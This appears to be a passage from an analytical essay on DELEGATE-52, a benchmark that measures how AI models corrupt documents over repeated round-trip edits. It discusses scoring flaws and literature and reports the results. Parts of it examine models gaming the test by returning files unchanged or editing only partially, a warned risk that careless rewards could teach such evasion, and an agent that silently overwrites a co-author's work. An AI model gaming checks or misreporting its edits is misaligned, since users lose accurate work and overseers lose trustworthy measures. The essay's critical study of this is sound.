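A greedy program, which takes the best pair first, will match P with p. That leaves Q with q, and the average is 0.5. Matching P with q and Q with p gives a better average of 0.8. According to *Object Aligner*, common tools for comparing JSON, a widely used format of nested fields, match list items greedily and may therefore overstate the damage. Forty entries can be matched with forty others in about 8 × 10^47 ways, but the Hungarian algorithm, a method from 1955 that *FOLBench* also uses, finds the best solution without trying them all.

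An optimal matching can understate a model's errors. Suppose a model deletes a $12 stationery payment of 2 March and invents another for the same amount on 9 March. The matching pairs the two and reports a single wrong date, although a bookkeeper would see one missing payment and one that never happened. In a family tree, matching people by name and birth date alone would ignore how they are related, so the matching also has to take parents, spouses and children into account.

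Text overlap is also a poor measure of faithfulness in code. *CrystalBLEU* (2022) points out that programming languages are more verbose than ordinary language and have stricter syntax, so even unrelated programs share a lot of text. Running the programs, as IdentityChain does, avoids this problem but checks only the inputs someone chose to test.

A test can easily miss an error in the invoice function, which has a default tax rate of 0.20. If a model changes the default to 0.02, a test with an empty invoice still passes because the total is zero at any rate. Tests that specify the rate also pass because they don't use the default. Only a test that omits the rate and includes at least one priced item exposes the change.

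Invariants are rules that every valid file of a given kind must satisfy, such as the rule that each transaction adds up to zero. The treasurer can check them even when nobody has a correct version of the file to compare against. The ledger program Beancount comes with a checker called `bean-check`. According to the user notes in *beancount*, it loads the file, runs any plugins the user has set up, makes some further checks and prints nothing if it finds no errors.

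But a file can satisfy all the rules and still be wrong. The balance check misses an error that the model makes in both amounts of an entry. It also misses deleted entries, and even an empty ledger passes. A stronger check compares the bank account's balance in the ledger with a stated balance for a certain date, which would expose both kinds of error unless the model also changed the stated balance.

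Family trees have invariants as well. A link from a child to a family needs a matching link back, and nobody can be both a spouse and a child in the same family. The change to Anna's record breaks the first rule because F7 doesn't list her as a child. If the model also adds her to F7 and removes her from F1, the links all match again, but Anna's recorded parents are still wrong.

### The right fields with the wrong values

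Benchmarks for structured output involve similar choices, although they test whether a model can produce a file rather than preserve one. *StructEval* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) covers 44 types of task, in which models write a file from a description or convert a file from one format to another. For text formats such as JSON, 20% of the score depends on whether the file parses, and 80% on the share of required elements that a program finds in it.

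The program looks for these elements by their path. For example, `planet.moons[0].name` requires the first moon in a planet's list to have a name, but doesn't specify which name. For conversions, a language model derives the rules from the source file's field names, nesting and lists. Under these rules, a model could get every amount wrong when converting a ledger to another format and still earn full marks.

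Rules that check only structure can miss errors and also penalize correct work. One task in *StructEval* asks for details of an invented scientific article, including exactly two authors and a list of keywords. The rules check for the first author's name and the second author's affiliation, but they would not detect a third author. They also check for a third keyword, although the instructions don't specify a number, so a file with two keywords would lose marks despite following every instruction.

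For formats that produce a picture, such as web pages, Jiang and colleagues base 70% of the score on questions about the rendered image and use another model, GPT-4.1-mini, to check them. In a sample of 397 questions, human reviewers considered 89% fair, and the model judged 98% of the fair ones correctly. The unfair ones were typically about things the image didn't show, such as exact numbers, which would matter most in a financial chart.

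*The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026) measures how much this distinction between form and content matters. Models must extract information from text, images and audio into JSON. Nearly all of them can produce valid JSON, but the best score for correct values was 83.0% for text, 67.2% for images and 23.7% for audio. Extraction is harder than copying an amount from a file that already contains it, but these results still show that a valid file is weak evidence of a correct one.

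*Structure-BiEval* (2026) scores structure and content separately. It measures structure by tree edit distance, and it splits content into small statements that it compares one by one. If a model moves a customer's address out of the customer's record to the top level of the file, every value is still correct, but the address is no longer linked to the customer. The structure score falls, which indicates a structural error. A single combined score could fall by the same amount for a wrong house number, so the user couldn't tell the two errors apart.

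### What partial credit can conceal

Partial credit makes sense because a ledger with one wrong amount is better than an empty one. But many artefacts are useful only if they are entirely right, or if somebody knows where the errors are. Although the $800 ledger's score of 0.975 fairly describes how much content survived, the treasurer can't file accounts that contain errors.

Averaging scores across runs also hides how errors are distributed. Suppose a model edits the 40-entry ledger 40 times, starting afresh each time, and gets one amount wrong on every run. Each file scores 0.975, as does the average. A second model that returns 39 perfect ledgers and one empty file has the same average, but it has produced 39 usable files while the first has produced none, and its one failure is easy to notice. Reporting the share of perfect reconstructions next to the average would distinguish the two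 models.

An error's penalty can also have little to do with how hard the error is to find. A missing bracket may prevent a JSON file from parsing, so a strict scoring function has no elements to compare and gives the file 0. But the software reports the fault as soon as anyone opens the file, and a person may be able to fix it in seconds. The wrong amount in the ledger lowers the score by 2.5 points and could go unnoticed until the audit.

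An error also lowers the score more in a shorter document. Laban and colleagues call a round trip a critical failure if it lowers the score by at least 10 points. If one wrong field makes the whole entry count as wrong, the change from $200 to $800 lowers the score by 2.5 points in a ledger with 40 entries and by 12.5 points in a ledger with eight. Only the second is a critical failure, although the accounts are wrong by $600 in both.

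Weights have a similar effect. Under the recipe function's 40/40/20 split, losing all the tips lowers the score by 20 points. If a recipe has ten ingredients and a wrong amount counts as a lost ingredient, mistakenly listing 800 g of butter lowers it by 4, though most cooks would rather lose the tips than have the wrong amount of butter. No choice of weights suits every user of a file, since an auditor and a grant writer may care about different parts of the same ledger.

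This makes comparisons between domains unreliable. If models score 98% on one kind of file and 93% on another, they may be worse at the second, or its scoring function may penalize the same mistake more heavily. The ablation rule limits how lenient a function can be about missing blocks, but not how harsh, and it sets no common penalty for wrong values.

The difficulty is greatest in a small experiment with photographs that Laban and colleagues ran alongside the main one. Models made edits, such as turning foliage to autumn colours, and then reversed them. Half of the similarity score depends on the structure of the image, a quarter on its overall distribution of colours, and a quarter on differences between individual pixels. The researchers adjusted these weights until the results looked sensible. Light blurring scores between 0.87 and 0.97, conversion to black and white between 0.60 and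 0.80, and random noise below 0.10.

After 20 interactions, the best image models scored 28% to 30%, compared with 70% to 80% for the best models on text. Laban and colleagues conclude that image models do far more damage, which is probably true, since even a photograph that has lost all its colour scores 70%. But the gap of 40 or 50 points has no definite meaning. A ledger that has lost 12 of its 40 transactions would also score 70%, and there is no basis for treating that loss as equivalent to a photograph's loss of colour.

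Comparisons between models on the same files are safer, because the same functions score every model. But the ranking can still depend on the scoring if models fail in different ways. Suppose one model deletes two of 40 ledger entries and another gets the amounts wrong in four. If a wrong amount makes the whole entry count as wrong, the first model scores 95% and the second 90%. If each of an entry's five fields earns separate credit, the first still scores 95%, but the second scores 98%.

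## Does a round-trip score measure good editing?

A model that ignores every instruction and returns the ledger unchanged gets a perfect reconstruction score. If the treasurer asks it to split the file by expense category and then, in the next session, to merge the pieces, it returns the same file both times. The similarity function compares that file with the seed document and measures no difference, so DELEGATE-52 would rank this model above every real one.

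Laban and colleagues looked for this kind of evasion in the results of their main experiment. They sampled round trips from all 19 models and from five score bands, ranging from "collapsed" (below 20%) to "perfect" (98% or more). For each of 12,409 forward and backward steps, GPT 5.4 read the instruction and the document before and after the edit. It judged whether the tested model had attempted the edit, not whether the result was correct, and chose one of eight labels, such as fully executed, partially executed or not executed.

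By this count, the models carried out the instruction fully or partly in 93.8% of steps. In 3.0% of steps, they returned the input unchanged, produced almost nothing or wrote something unrelated. The ten best models did this in 1.7% of steps. Even in the collapsed band, 82.3% of steps were real attempts. In another 8% of that band's steps, the instruction was impossible to follow, typically because earlier damage had removed the material it referred to.

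Laban and colleagues treat the collapsed band as the critical test because it shows that low scores come from botched edits, not refusals. The perfect band matters more for the objection about unchanged files, since a model that skips the work gets a perfect score. Compliance rose with the score, so outright evasion must be rare among the perfect results. But the model carried out only part of the instruction in 9.5% of the steps in the perfect band. Each round trip has two steps, so between 9.5% and 19% of the perfect round trips in the sample contained at least one partial edit.

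A round-trip score can be perfect even when the model completes only part of the edit. Suppose a ledger has 40 transactions in dollars and the model converts only the first 25 to euros. If the next session converts those 25 back and leaves the other 15 alone, the score is 1, even though the first edit left the ledger in two currencies.

Across the whole sample, 16.7% of steps were partial, and Laban and colleagues acknowledge that their scores may slightly overstate what models can do. But a partial edit can also lower the score. If the backward session treats all 40 amounts as euros, it will convert 15 dollar amounts that it should have left alone. Partial edits were about twice as common in the low and middle bands as in the perfect band, which suggests that they accompany damage more often than they hide it. Another possible explanation is that weaker models make more partial edits and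 also do more damage.

The judge, GPT 5.4, is a weak point in this analysis. It is also one of the 19 models, so it assessed some of its own edits, and its document similarity ratings agreed only moderately with the domain scores. Laban and colleagues argue that it is easier to tell whether a model attempted an edit than whether it got the edit right. That is plausible for an unchanged file, which an ordinary program could also detect by comparing the two versions. Full and partial execution are harder to tell apart, because the judge has to detect 15 unconverted amounts in a file of several thousand tokens. The 3.0% is therefore more dependable than the 16.7%, and Laban and colleagues don't report how often people would agree with the judge on either.

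The low rate of evasion may also not last. Laban and colleagues suggest that developers could train models in the work environments, but warn that a carelessly designed reward could teach a model to leave files unedited or attach a copy of the original. As far as anyone knows, the models behind the compliance figures had no such training.

### Errors that disappear on the way back

The reconstruction score can reflect an error in the transformed document only if the error survives the return trip. Laban and colleagues call this property "error faithfulness". It requires the backward step to produce different outputs from different inputs, so that a faulty document and a correct one don't end up the same.

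Splitting a ledger by category violates this condition. Suppose the model puts the $64.50 entry for train tickets in the office file. The entry still contains the account `Expenses:Travel`, so when the next session merges the files by date, the entry returns to its old place and the ledger scores 1. But the treasurer wanted the separate files, and the office file overstates office spending by $64.50.

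If each of the four made-up Hack Club entries goes into one of two files, there are 16 possible splits, and all 16 merge into a ledger with the same four entries. Even a wrong split therefore passes the round trip, because merging discards exactly the information that the forward edit was supposed to add. Sorting has the same weakness if the backward edit restores the old order from a separate record, because this erases any mistake in the new order.

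A model may also repair an error on the way back. In *Assessing the Latent Automated Program Repair Capabilities of Large Language Models*, Vallecillos Ruiz, Grishina and colleagues (2024) tried to fix faulty programs by having models translate them into another programming language, or into ordinary language, and back. They hypothesized that the round trip pulls code towards the patterns most common in a model's training data. If so, a model might well restore a missing bracket without being asked. A wrong amount is more likely to survive, because $42.80 entered in place of $48.20 looks just as normal.

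Some evidence suggests that current models leave oddities alone. In *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss*, Skorobogat, Prabhu and Bethge (2026) told models to translate faithfully and found that they reliably reproduced awkward phrasing instead of smoothing it out. Laban and colleagues also point to the real damage they found in low-scoring files, but a file whose errors vanished on the return trip would score high and so would not be among them.

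Two errors can also cancel out. Suppose a model converts a recipe from pounds to grams as if a pound were 500 g, when it is about 454 g. Two pounds of flour become 1,000 g. In the next session, the model makes the same mistake in reverse and writes two pounds again. The score is 1 even though every metric quantity was about 10% too high.

Laban and colleagues consider it improbable that errors cancel out, because language models work partly at random and don't make errors that systematically undo themselves. This is a good argument about slips such as swapped digits, since the backward session would have to swap the same two digits back. It is weaker for wrong facts, because the same model handles both sessions and is likely to apply the same wrong fact twice. This could happen in the benchmark, because the shortened instructions leave out standard conversions and the model has to supply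 them itself in both directions.

Misfiled entries and cancelled errors make scores too high, but scores are too low if the backward instruction has more than one correct result. For example, a family tree might record some births in Christiania and others in Oslo, two names for the same city. The forward edit changes them all to Oslo, and the backward edit asks for the historical names. A model might reasonably write Christiania for every birth before 1925, when the name changed. But if the genealogist had written Oslo for some of those births, the model loses points for not guessing which ones. A separate record of the original names would solve the problem, and Laban and colleagues' rules require each pair of instructions to define a single result.

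A low score doesn't show which step went wrong. If the $12 stationery payment is missing from the merged ledger, the forward session may have left it out of the office file, or the backward session may have overlooked it. Maveli and colleagues could mark each half separately, but most round-trip tests have no right answer for the halfway point. *M-GATE* (2026) is a benchmark in which models translate 100 English sentences into each of 29 languages and back. It also lists the mixing of forward and backward quality as a limitation.

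Laban and colleagues conclude that the score measures "content preservation through editing cycles", not the quality of any single edit. This limitation matters less for testing whether a ledger survives, since a payment lost while splitting the ledger by category or merging it again is missing from the final version. But users who ask for a ledger split by category want the split version. A relay of 20 interactions produces ten transformed documents of the kind a user would want, and the benchmark scores none of them.

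### Do round-trip scores track quality?

Translation researchers have disagreed about round-trip scores for decades, partly because they tested very different systems. Most of the evidence is old, but it shows when the method works and when it gives misleading results.

In *Round-Trip Translation*, Somers (2005) examined the then-popular habit of judging a free online translator by translating a text into a foreign language and back. Somers ran four texts of about 100 sentences each through five systems, which gave 20 pairs of scores. In each pair, one score compared the forward translation with a reference translation, and the other compared the returned text with the original. Somers calculated Pearson's correlation, r, which runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line.

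With BLEU, the correlation was −0.04, so the round-trip score did not predict the quality of the forward translation. The correlation was 0.61 with the F-score, another measure of matching words, but Somers still considered that far too low to be useful. For two of the four texts, the system with the best forward translation came fourth or fifth on the round trip.

In a second experiment, Somers tested whether a round trip could at least show how hard a text is to translate. Somers ran three hard texts and three easy ones, including *Goldilocks and the Three Bears*, through a single system. The forward BLEU scores separated the easy texts from the hard ones, but the round-trip scores made all six look about equally difficult.

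Somers blames word-for-word translation, which these systems fell back on when they couldn't analyse a sentence. The result is often nonsense, but it is easy to reverse. The online translator Babelfish turned "tit for tat" into the meaningless Portuguese "melharuco para o tat", and then back into a perfect "tit for tat". Conversely, an English sentence about a home page was translated into quite acceptable Italian but came back garbled. Somers cautioned that human ratings might have led to a different conclusion, because matching words raise the score on both measures even when the sentence makes no sense.

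*Revisiting Round-trip Translation for Quality Estimation* (Moon, Cho and Park, 2020) later supported that reservation. Its round-trip method compared meanings instead of words, and agreed with human judgments better than any entry in the 2019 WMT competition for estimating translation quality without a reference translation.

Zhuo, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Round-Trip Translation for Machine Translation Evaluation*, traced the old negative results to copying. They trained older, statistical translation systems for six language directions and ran each in two versions, one that copied unknown words into the translation and one that dropped them. A copied word usually counts as an error in the forward translation but comes back unchanged after the round trip. With copying, the correlation (r) between forward and round-trip scores was between −0.90 and −1.00, so systems that scored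 higher on the round trip produced worse forward translations. Without copying, r was between 0.99 and 1.00.

These last figures look too good. For German to English, r was 1.00, but Kendall's τ, which measures how well two rankings agree, was only 0.20. This suggests that a few extreme scores account for most of the near-perfect correlation.

Zhuo and colleagues used round-trip scores to predict how well five neural systems would do on news translation in ten language directions. To predict English-to-German quality, they could start with an English text and go through German, or start with a German text and go through English. Predictions from trips that started in the source language had an average r of 0.58, compared with 0.86 for trips that started in the target language. A likely reason is that the second kind of trip ends with the translation under test, so there is an original text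 to compare it with. DELEGATE-52 resembles the first kind, because the only original is the seed document and only the backward edit's output is compared with it. By the same logic, it probably measures backward edits better than forward ones.

Round-trip scores matched human ratings much less closely for individual sentences. The correlation was 0.22 for Chinese to English and 0.44 for English to German, compared with 0.47 and 0.64 for a model trained to estimate translation quality. An average over many texts is therefore more trustworthy than the result for one. In DELEGATE-52, the average over 310 work environments is probably also better evidence than the score for a single ledger.

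Zhuo and colleagues also showed how to detect a system that games the test. When they added two copying systems to a group of three to five genuine ones, the quality predicted from round trips correlated negatively with actual quality. When they translated each system's output back with all the systems instead of only the original one, the correlation rose to between 0.92 and 0.98. DELEGATE-52 could use the same check by having other models reverse each model's edits. The mistake about the 500 g pound would then cancel out only if both models made it, but the extra runs would cost more.

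The evidence for computer code has been more favourable from the start. *Unsupervised Evaluation of Code LLMs with Round-Trip Correctness* (Allamanis, Panthaplackel and Yin, 2024), a Google DeepMind study, tests models by having them describe a piece of code in words and then write new code from their own description. Existing tests checked whether the new code worked. Across five Google models, the success rate on these round trips correlated at r = 0.95 with the usual success rate on each of two established benchmarks, HumanEval and ARCADE. The rank correlation was 0.90, which with five models means that only two models, adjacent in the ranking, swapped places. Five models is a small sample, but three of them had the same number of parameters, so size alone doesn't explain the agreement.

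The round-trip scores were useful for ranking models, but they were poor estimates of how often a model succeeds. Gemini Pro solved 67.7% of the HumanEval problems from the original descriptions, but only 28.5% of its round trips worked. A bad description can spoil a round trip even if the model writes code well.

Allamanis and colleagues also measured how much the forward step contributed. They replaced the model's description with an empty request to implement the missing code, and Gemini Pro still produced working code 16.5% of the time. The description accounted for only 12 points of its 28.5% score, and it added nothing for the weakest model. In a similar control for DELEGATE-52, a model would rebuild the seed document without seeing the transformed version. This would show how much it could fill in from memory or from the distractors. Laban and colleagues avoided famous documents to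 reduce the role of memory, but they don't report such a control.

Answer keys have faults too. Allamanis and colleagues tested two Gemini models on 1,000 real code edits paired with reviewers' comments. One comment had little to do with the edit that followed it. Gemini Pro's three descriptions of that edit all led back to exactly the right code, but they scored almost zero against the reviewer's comment. If experts wrote answers for all 2,125 edit tasks in DELEGATE-52, some of those answers would also be wrong.

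The models in these older studies are all obsolete. Skorobogat and colleagues compared more recent models' round-trip translation scores with their ratings on LMArena, a site where users judge models' answers. They tested three open models, each with and without extended reasoning, and found a rank correlation of 0.94. With six entries, that again means the two rankings differed by one swap between neighbours. Scores on a multilingual mathematics test had a correlation of −0.09 with the user ratings.

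Nobody has published a comparable figure for document editing. Specialists would need to grade a sample of the transformed ledgers, family trees and programs, so that researchers could check whether the models with the best reconstruction scores also made the best forward edits. The results for translation and code suggest that they probably would when scores are averaged over many files. The results are weaker evidence for edits such as category splits, where the backward step discards the forward step's work.

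### Bias from the quality checks

Laban and colleagues used two OpenAI models, GPT 5.2 and GPT 5 Mini, to find faulty edit tasks. OpenAI also made 12 of the 19 models in the main experiment, so the repairs that followed may have helped its models more than others.

The parsers are one possible source of bias. The researchers loosened them after finding that they had rejected correct files over small differences in format. If GPT 5.2 tends to put an extra blank line in a certain place, the parser probably accepts it by now. But a harmless formatting quirk found only in the output of a Mistral or Moonshot model may never have come up in testing, and could still lower that model's score.

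The instructions raise the same problem. The researchers could clarify an instruction that confused both GPT models, or add a reminder about what to preserve, but they would not have noticed an instruction that confused only Claude.

Deleting tasks may have had a larger effect. If the language model that reviewed the low-scoring tasks sometimes mistook a difficult task for an impossible one, the benchmark lost some of its hardest tasks and became easier for every model. The reviewing model checked a task only if both GPT models did badly on it, so the deleted tasks may include some that other models could have done. Laban and colleagues don't report how many tasks they deleted.

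Any such bias was too small to put an OpenAI model in first place, since Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro won by a wide margin, but it could affect closer results. After 20 interactions, Claude 4.6 Opus was only 1.6 points ahead of GPT 5.4, and if the benchmark slightly favoured OpenAI's models, the true gap is larger. Claude models also helped to build the benchmark, which may have biased it in their favour. Repeating the checks with models from several companies would show whether the ranking depends on which models do the checking.

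### What the design leaves out

The benchmark can't include edits that are meant to be irreversible. For example, a charity may need to remove donors' names before it publishes its accounts, and a model that saved the names in a separate file would defeat the purpose. The benchmark also contains almost no open-ended writing. It does include fiction, but Laban and colleagues had to use a specialised scoring method for it.

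Each instruction in DELEGATE-52 is complete, and the model has one turn to carry it out. A real treasurer might ask for a split by category, look at the result and then explain that student workshops count as travel. Laban and colleagues expect such conversations to increase the damage, because their earlier research found that models perform worse when users reveal what they want over several turns. But a conversation also gives the user a chance to point out mistakes, so the net effect is uncertain.

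The absence of human review has a clearer effect. A treasurer who opened a ledger and found half the entries missing would go back to the previous version. In a relay, the next session continues with the damaged file, and every later score includes the loss. For anyone who at least glances at the file, the benchmark therefore overstates the lasting harm from obvious failures, but not from a $48.20 payment that has become $42.80, because a glance wouldn't reveal it.

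Laban and colleagues report no human baseline, so it is unknown whether a bookkeeper would do better. A person would probably split the ledger by cutting and pasting, which leaves the amounts unchanged, but might forget an entry or paste one twice. Even a careful person might lose an entry over ten round trips.

A human baseline would also help to distinguish errors caused by the task from errors caused by the model. If careful accountants averaged 97% on a task, the missing three points would probably come from the instructions or the parser. Testing people in all 52 fields would be expensive, but a few fields would be enough to show whether the best models are close to human performance.

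In May 2026, after the paper had attracted wide discussion, Microsoft published a clarification of the results. It describes DELEGATE-52 as a diagnostic tool that measures corruption, not overall model capability, task success or user outcomes such as satisfaction. Microsoft also stresses that many deployed systems add checks and human oversight that the experiment lacked, and that the findings do not show that AI lacks practical value at work.

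The clarification agrees with the original paper's appendix, where Laban and colleagues say the score measures only whether content is preserved. It is harder to reconcile with the main text, where they call a model "ready" for delegated work in a field if it scores at least 98% after 20 interactions. A model could meet that standard even if it put train tickets in the office file every time, as long as it merged the files correctly afterwards.

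## How much do models lose over long sequences of edits?

All 19 models in the main DELEGATE-52 experiment damaged the files they edited. After 20 interactions, the best of them, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had an average reconstruction score of 80.9%, and the worst, OpenAI's small GPT 5 Nano, had 10.0%. The average across all 19 was just under 50%.

These results describe the models of early 2026. The newest OpenAI model among them is a version of GPT 5.4 dated 5 March 2026. Epoch AI's public database *Models* lists six models that OpenAI and Anthropic released between April and September 2026 and that score higher on general capability than an OpenAI model dated 5 March.

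Laban and colleagues ran a relay of ten round trips in each of the 310 work environments, so every model had to carry out 6,200 instructions. For each instruction, the model received all the files in the environment, including the distractors, and wrote out the new version in a single reply, without tools. Seven of the models scored as follows, in per cent:

| Model | After 2 interactions | After 10 | After 20 |
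|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 86.6 | 80.9 |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 94.2 | 79.5 | 73.1 |
| GPT 5.4 | 94.3 | 79.4 | 71.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1 | 73.3 | 64.1 |
| GPT 5 | 91.5 | 62.1 | 48.3 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 82.4 | 46.1 | 35.5 |
| GPT 4o | 45.6 | 18.8 | 14.7 |

Kimi K2.5 comes from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and Mistral Large 3 from the French company Mistral.

### The headline figure of 25%

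Laban and colleagues report that even frontier models corrupt an average of 25% of document content. The figure comes from the top three models in the table, which lost 19.1, 26.9 and 28.5 points, or 24.8 on average. Counting the next two, GPT 5.2 and Claude 4.6 Sonnet, as frontier models would raise the average loss to 28.5 points, because each lost about 34. In its note of May 2026, Microsoft gives a range of roughly 19% to 34% for strong models. It doesn't name them, but the range fits these five.

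"25% of the content" is a loose reading of a weighted similarity score. Under the ablation rule, a file that has lost a quarter of its blocks may score at most 75%, so a file that scores 75% should have lost no more than a quarter of them. The rule sets no such limit for wrong values. In the made-up ledger, which has 40 entries of five fields each, if one wrong field spoils a whole entry, ten wrong amounts lower the score by 25 points, although 190 of the 200 fields are still right. If each field counts separately, all 40 amounts could be wrong and the ledger would still score 80%.

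The score measures how much of a document is intact at the end, but press coverage has also reported it as how often models make mistakes. According to IT Brew's *can you block the breach*, the three models "corrupted data about one-quarter of the time". If a score falls from 100% to 75% at a constant rate over ten steps, each step loses about 2.8% of what remains. Losses in real relays are much less even. The average combines files that come through almost undamaged with files that lose a large part of their content in a single round trip, so few documents lose exactly a quarter.

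### From the first round trip to the tenth

GPT 5.4 scores 94.3% after one round trip. If it preserved the same share of the document every time, it would score about 56% after ten (0.943^10). It scores 71.5% instead, because it loses a smaller share in later round trips. It loses 20.6 points in the first five and 7.9 in the next five.

Losses slow down in later round trips partly because the tasks have usually started to repeat by the eighth, and repeated edits do far less damage. Laban and colleagues expect the final scores would be even lower if every environment had ten different tasks. Fragile files also tend to fail early, and a model can't delete an entry it has already deleted. The slowdown is therefore weak evidence that a model gets more careful, or that a file is safe once it has survived a few edits.

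Models with similar scores after one round trip can differ widely later. GPT 5 and Kimi K2.5 score 91.5% and 91.1% after the first round trip. After the second, GPT 5 falls to 80.9%, while Kimi K2.5 still has 86.1%, and by the end they are nearly 16 points apart. Google's smaller Gemini 3 Flash starts 6.4 points behind Mistral Large 3 but finishes 0.3 points ahead.

The 19 models rank in nearly the same order after two interactions as after 20. The Spearman correlation between the two rankings is 0.97, and no model moves by more than three places. A test with a single round trip would have identified the best model and put most of the others in roughly the right order. Laban and colleagues write in their introduction that performance after two interactions doesn't predict performance after 20, but the more cautious claim in their results section, that it doesn't always do so, is correct.

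The main problem with a short test is that it gives a poor estimate of how much damage a model does over many edits. GPT 4.1, an OpenAI model from April 2025, is 5.4 points behind GPT 5.4 after one round trip and 22 points behind after ten. The treasurer could probably use a short test to choose between two models, unless they scored close together, but would need a long test to decide whether to leave a ledger to the better one for a year.

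Small differences in the final scores also mean little. Laban and colleagues ran a separate set of relays with one environment from each of 50 domains. GPT 5.4 scored 66.9% after 20 interactions, compared with 71.5% in the main experiment, and GPT 5.1 scored 56.8%, compared with 60.5%. GPT 5.2 scored almost the same in both. The main experiment used six times as many environments, which evens out more of this variation, but the 1.6-point gap between Claude 4.6 Opus and GPT 5.4 is still too small to show which is better. Gemini 3.1 Pro's lead of almost eight points is much more reliable.

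### A hundred interactions

Laban and colleagues extended the relay to 50 round trips for four OpenAI models to see whether the damage eventually stops. They reused the existing tasks, so in an environment with seven tasks, each model did each one about seven times.

GPT 5.4 scored 72.9% after 20 interactions, 66.2% after 50 and 58.7% after 100. GPT 4.1 scored 49.3%, 39.3% and 33.3% at the same points. The other two models scored 50.4% and 42.6% after 100 interactions.

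The damage slows but doesn't stop. GPT 5.4 lost 27.1 points in the first ten round trips and 14.2 in the next 40. Over the last 25, it still lost about 0.3 points per round trip, even though it had already done all the edits several times. A hundred different requests would probably do more harm than these repeated ones, for the same reason that alternating tasks does more harm than repeating one. But a bookkeeper making that many requests would very likely notice that a ledger had lost a large share of its entries. The slow loss matters more if it consists of wrong values in a file that still looks complete.

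All these relays have only one editor at work at a time. *RevGuard* (2026), a paper on safeguards for AI document editing, describes how a shared file can lose content even if the model makes its own edit correctly. In its example, an agent has to change the title of a scientific paper. While it is working, a co-author revises a section of the same file. The agent then writes back the whole file as it first read it, with the new title, and erases the co-author's revision. The file still compiles and the title is correct, so nothing draws attention to the loss. A model with a perfect reconstruction score could also do this. In an office where several people work on the same ledger, these losses would add to those that DELEGATE-52 measures.

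### Python and the other 51 domains

Laban and colleagues call a model "ready" in a domain if it scores at least 98%. Python is the only domain in which most models are ready, with 17 of the 19 reaching the threshold. Gemini 3.1 Pro is ready in 11 of the 52 domains. In more than 80% of the 988 combinations of a model and a domain, the final score is 80% or lower.

Microsoft puts the average loss for Python at less than 1%, even though that average includes some very weak models. Three of the 19 models have an average score below 20% across all domains. Only two models miss the threshold in Python, so at least one of those three reaches it, returning Python programs almost intact even though it ruins most other files.

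General ability can't explain that, so the cause must be something about Python. One likely reason is training. Laban and colleagues point to earlier findings that models do best in fields where a program can check the answer, which lets developers reward a model automatically for getting it right. Developers can run a Python program to see whether it works, but they can't check a recipe that way. Training data also includes a great deal of Python code. The Python similarity function may also be more lenient than others, for instance about comments. The weak model's success makes this worth checking, though leniency alone is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

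A model needs only 98% to count as "ready" in a domain, so it can still make errors there, although Laban and colleagues describe the Python results as lossless. If each field in the 40-entry ledger counts separately, a file with four wrong amounts still scores exactly 98%. Because the score is averaged over a domain's files, a single file can lose more. A domain has at most six environments, and if five files come back perfect and the sixth loses 12 points, the average is 98%. The model would count as "ready" even though one of the six files had suffered a critical failure.

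With so few files, a small change in one file's score can also determine whether a model passes. If the sixth file loses 13 points instead of 12, the average drops just below 98% and the model fails. The count of 11 domains for Gemini 3.1 Pro is therefore approximate, and another set of relays could easily add or remove a few. A single file has much less effect on the broader result that the best model falls short in most domains.

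Outside Python, the results vary widely. Laban and colleagues name database files as another strong domain, and earnings statements and music notation as weak ones. They also give average scores by category for GPT 5.2 after a single round trip:

| Category | GPT 5.2, one round trip |
|---|---|
| Science & Engineering | 97.3% |
| Code & Configuration | 95.6% |
| Creative & Media | 94.4% |
| Structured Records | 91.5% |
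| Everyday | 89.9% |

Ledgers and family trees both belong to Structured Records, where GPT 5.2 loses 8.5 points in one round trip, about three times its loss on scientific and engineering files. The comparison is rough because each domain has its own rules for penalizing errors. A category average is also a poor guide to any particular kind of file. Python files score well, for instance, but their category, Code & Configuration, does not rank first.

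GPT 5.2 preserves crystal structures and molecules better than structured records such as ledgers, which is surprising because ledgers have short entries, fixed fields and simple arithmetic. Laban and colleagues warn users not to generalize from one field to another. A programmer who has delegated code to a model for months without trouble has learned very little about how well it will edit accounts.

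### The trial with photographs

The image experiment was much smaller. Laban and colleagues took six public-domain photographs from Wikipedia, reduced them to 512 by 512 pixels and wrote six or seven pairs of edits for each. The edits included adding monsoon rain, repainting the scene in the style of Van Gogh and replacing chicken with salmon. The researchers instructed the nine image models to change as little as possible beyond each edit.

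Google's Gemini 3 Pro Image scored highest after one round trip, at 63.2%, but fell to 27.9% after five and ended at 30.0% after ten. Gemini 3.1 Flash Image, also from Google, started at 55.6% and had the highest score after ten, at 30.4%. Instruct Pix2Pix, the oldest kind of model in the trial, finished last with 11.4%.

Only the best text models do better after 20 interactions than the image models do after two, although Laban and colleagues make this claim about text models in general. Thirteen of the 19 text models ended below Gemini 3 Pro Image's first score of 63.2%.

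A more serious problem is that even a perfect editor couldn't reverse many of these edits. Once a model has replaced the chicken with salmon, the picture no longer shows what the chicken looked like. The next session starts from that picture alone, so the model has to invent a new chicken, which will differ from the original. The Van Gogh style likewise removes fine detail that nobody could recover. The model can't save the missing information in a separate file, as it does in many of the text tasks, because each image environment consists of a single picture.

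The low scores therefore reflect both damage that a better model could avoid and losses built into the tasks. The trial shows that the same procedure can be run on pictures, and the photographs in the gallery of results drift visibly from the originals. But nobody knows what score a perfect editor would get, so the trial doesn't show how far image models are from preserving a photograph.

Unlike the text models, most of the image models do nearly all their damage in the first five round trips, after which their scores move up and down by a few points. By then, the scores may not be able to fall much further, because even two unrelated photographs with similar colours would have some similarity by this measure, and 20% or 30% may be close to that level. Scoring pairs of unrelated photographs would test this.

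### Progress between models

OpenAI's models make it possible to follow progress over time, because Laban and colleagues tested so many of them and give the date of each version:

| Model | Date of version | After 20 interactions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT 4o | November 2024 | 14.7% |
| o1 | December 2024 | 48.1% |
| GPT 4.1 | April 2025 | 49.5% |
| GPT 5 | August 2025 | 48.3% |
| GPT 5.1 | November 2025 | 60.5% |
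| GPT 5.2 | December 2025 | 66.1% |
| GPT 5.4 | March 2026 | 71.5% |

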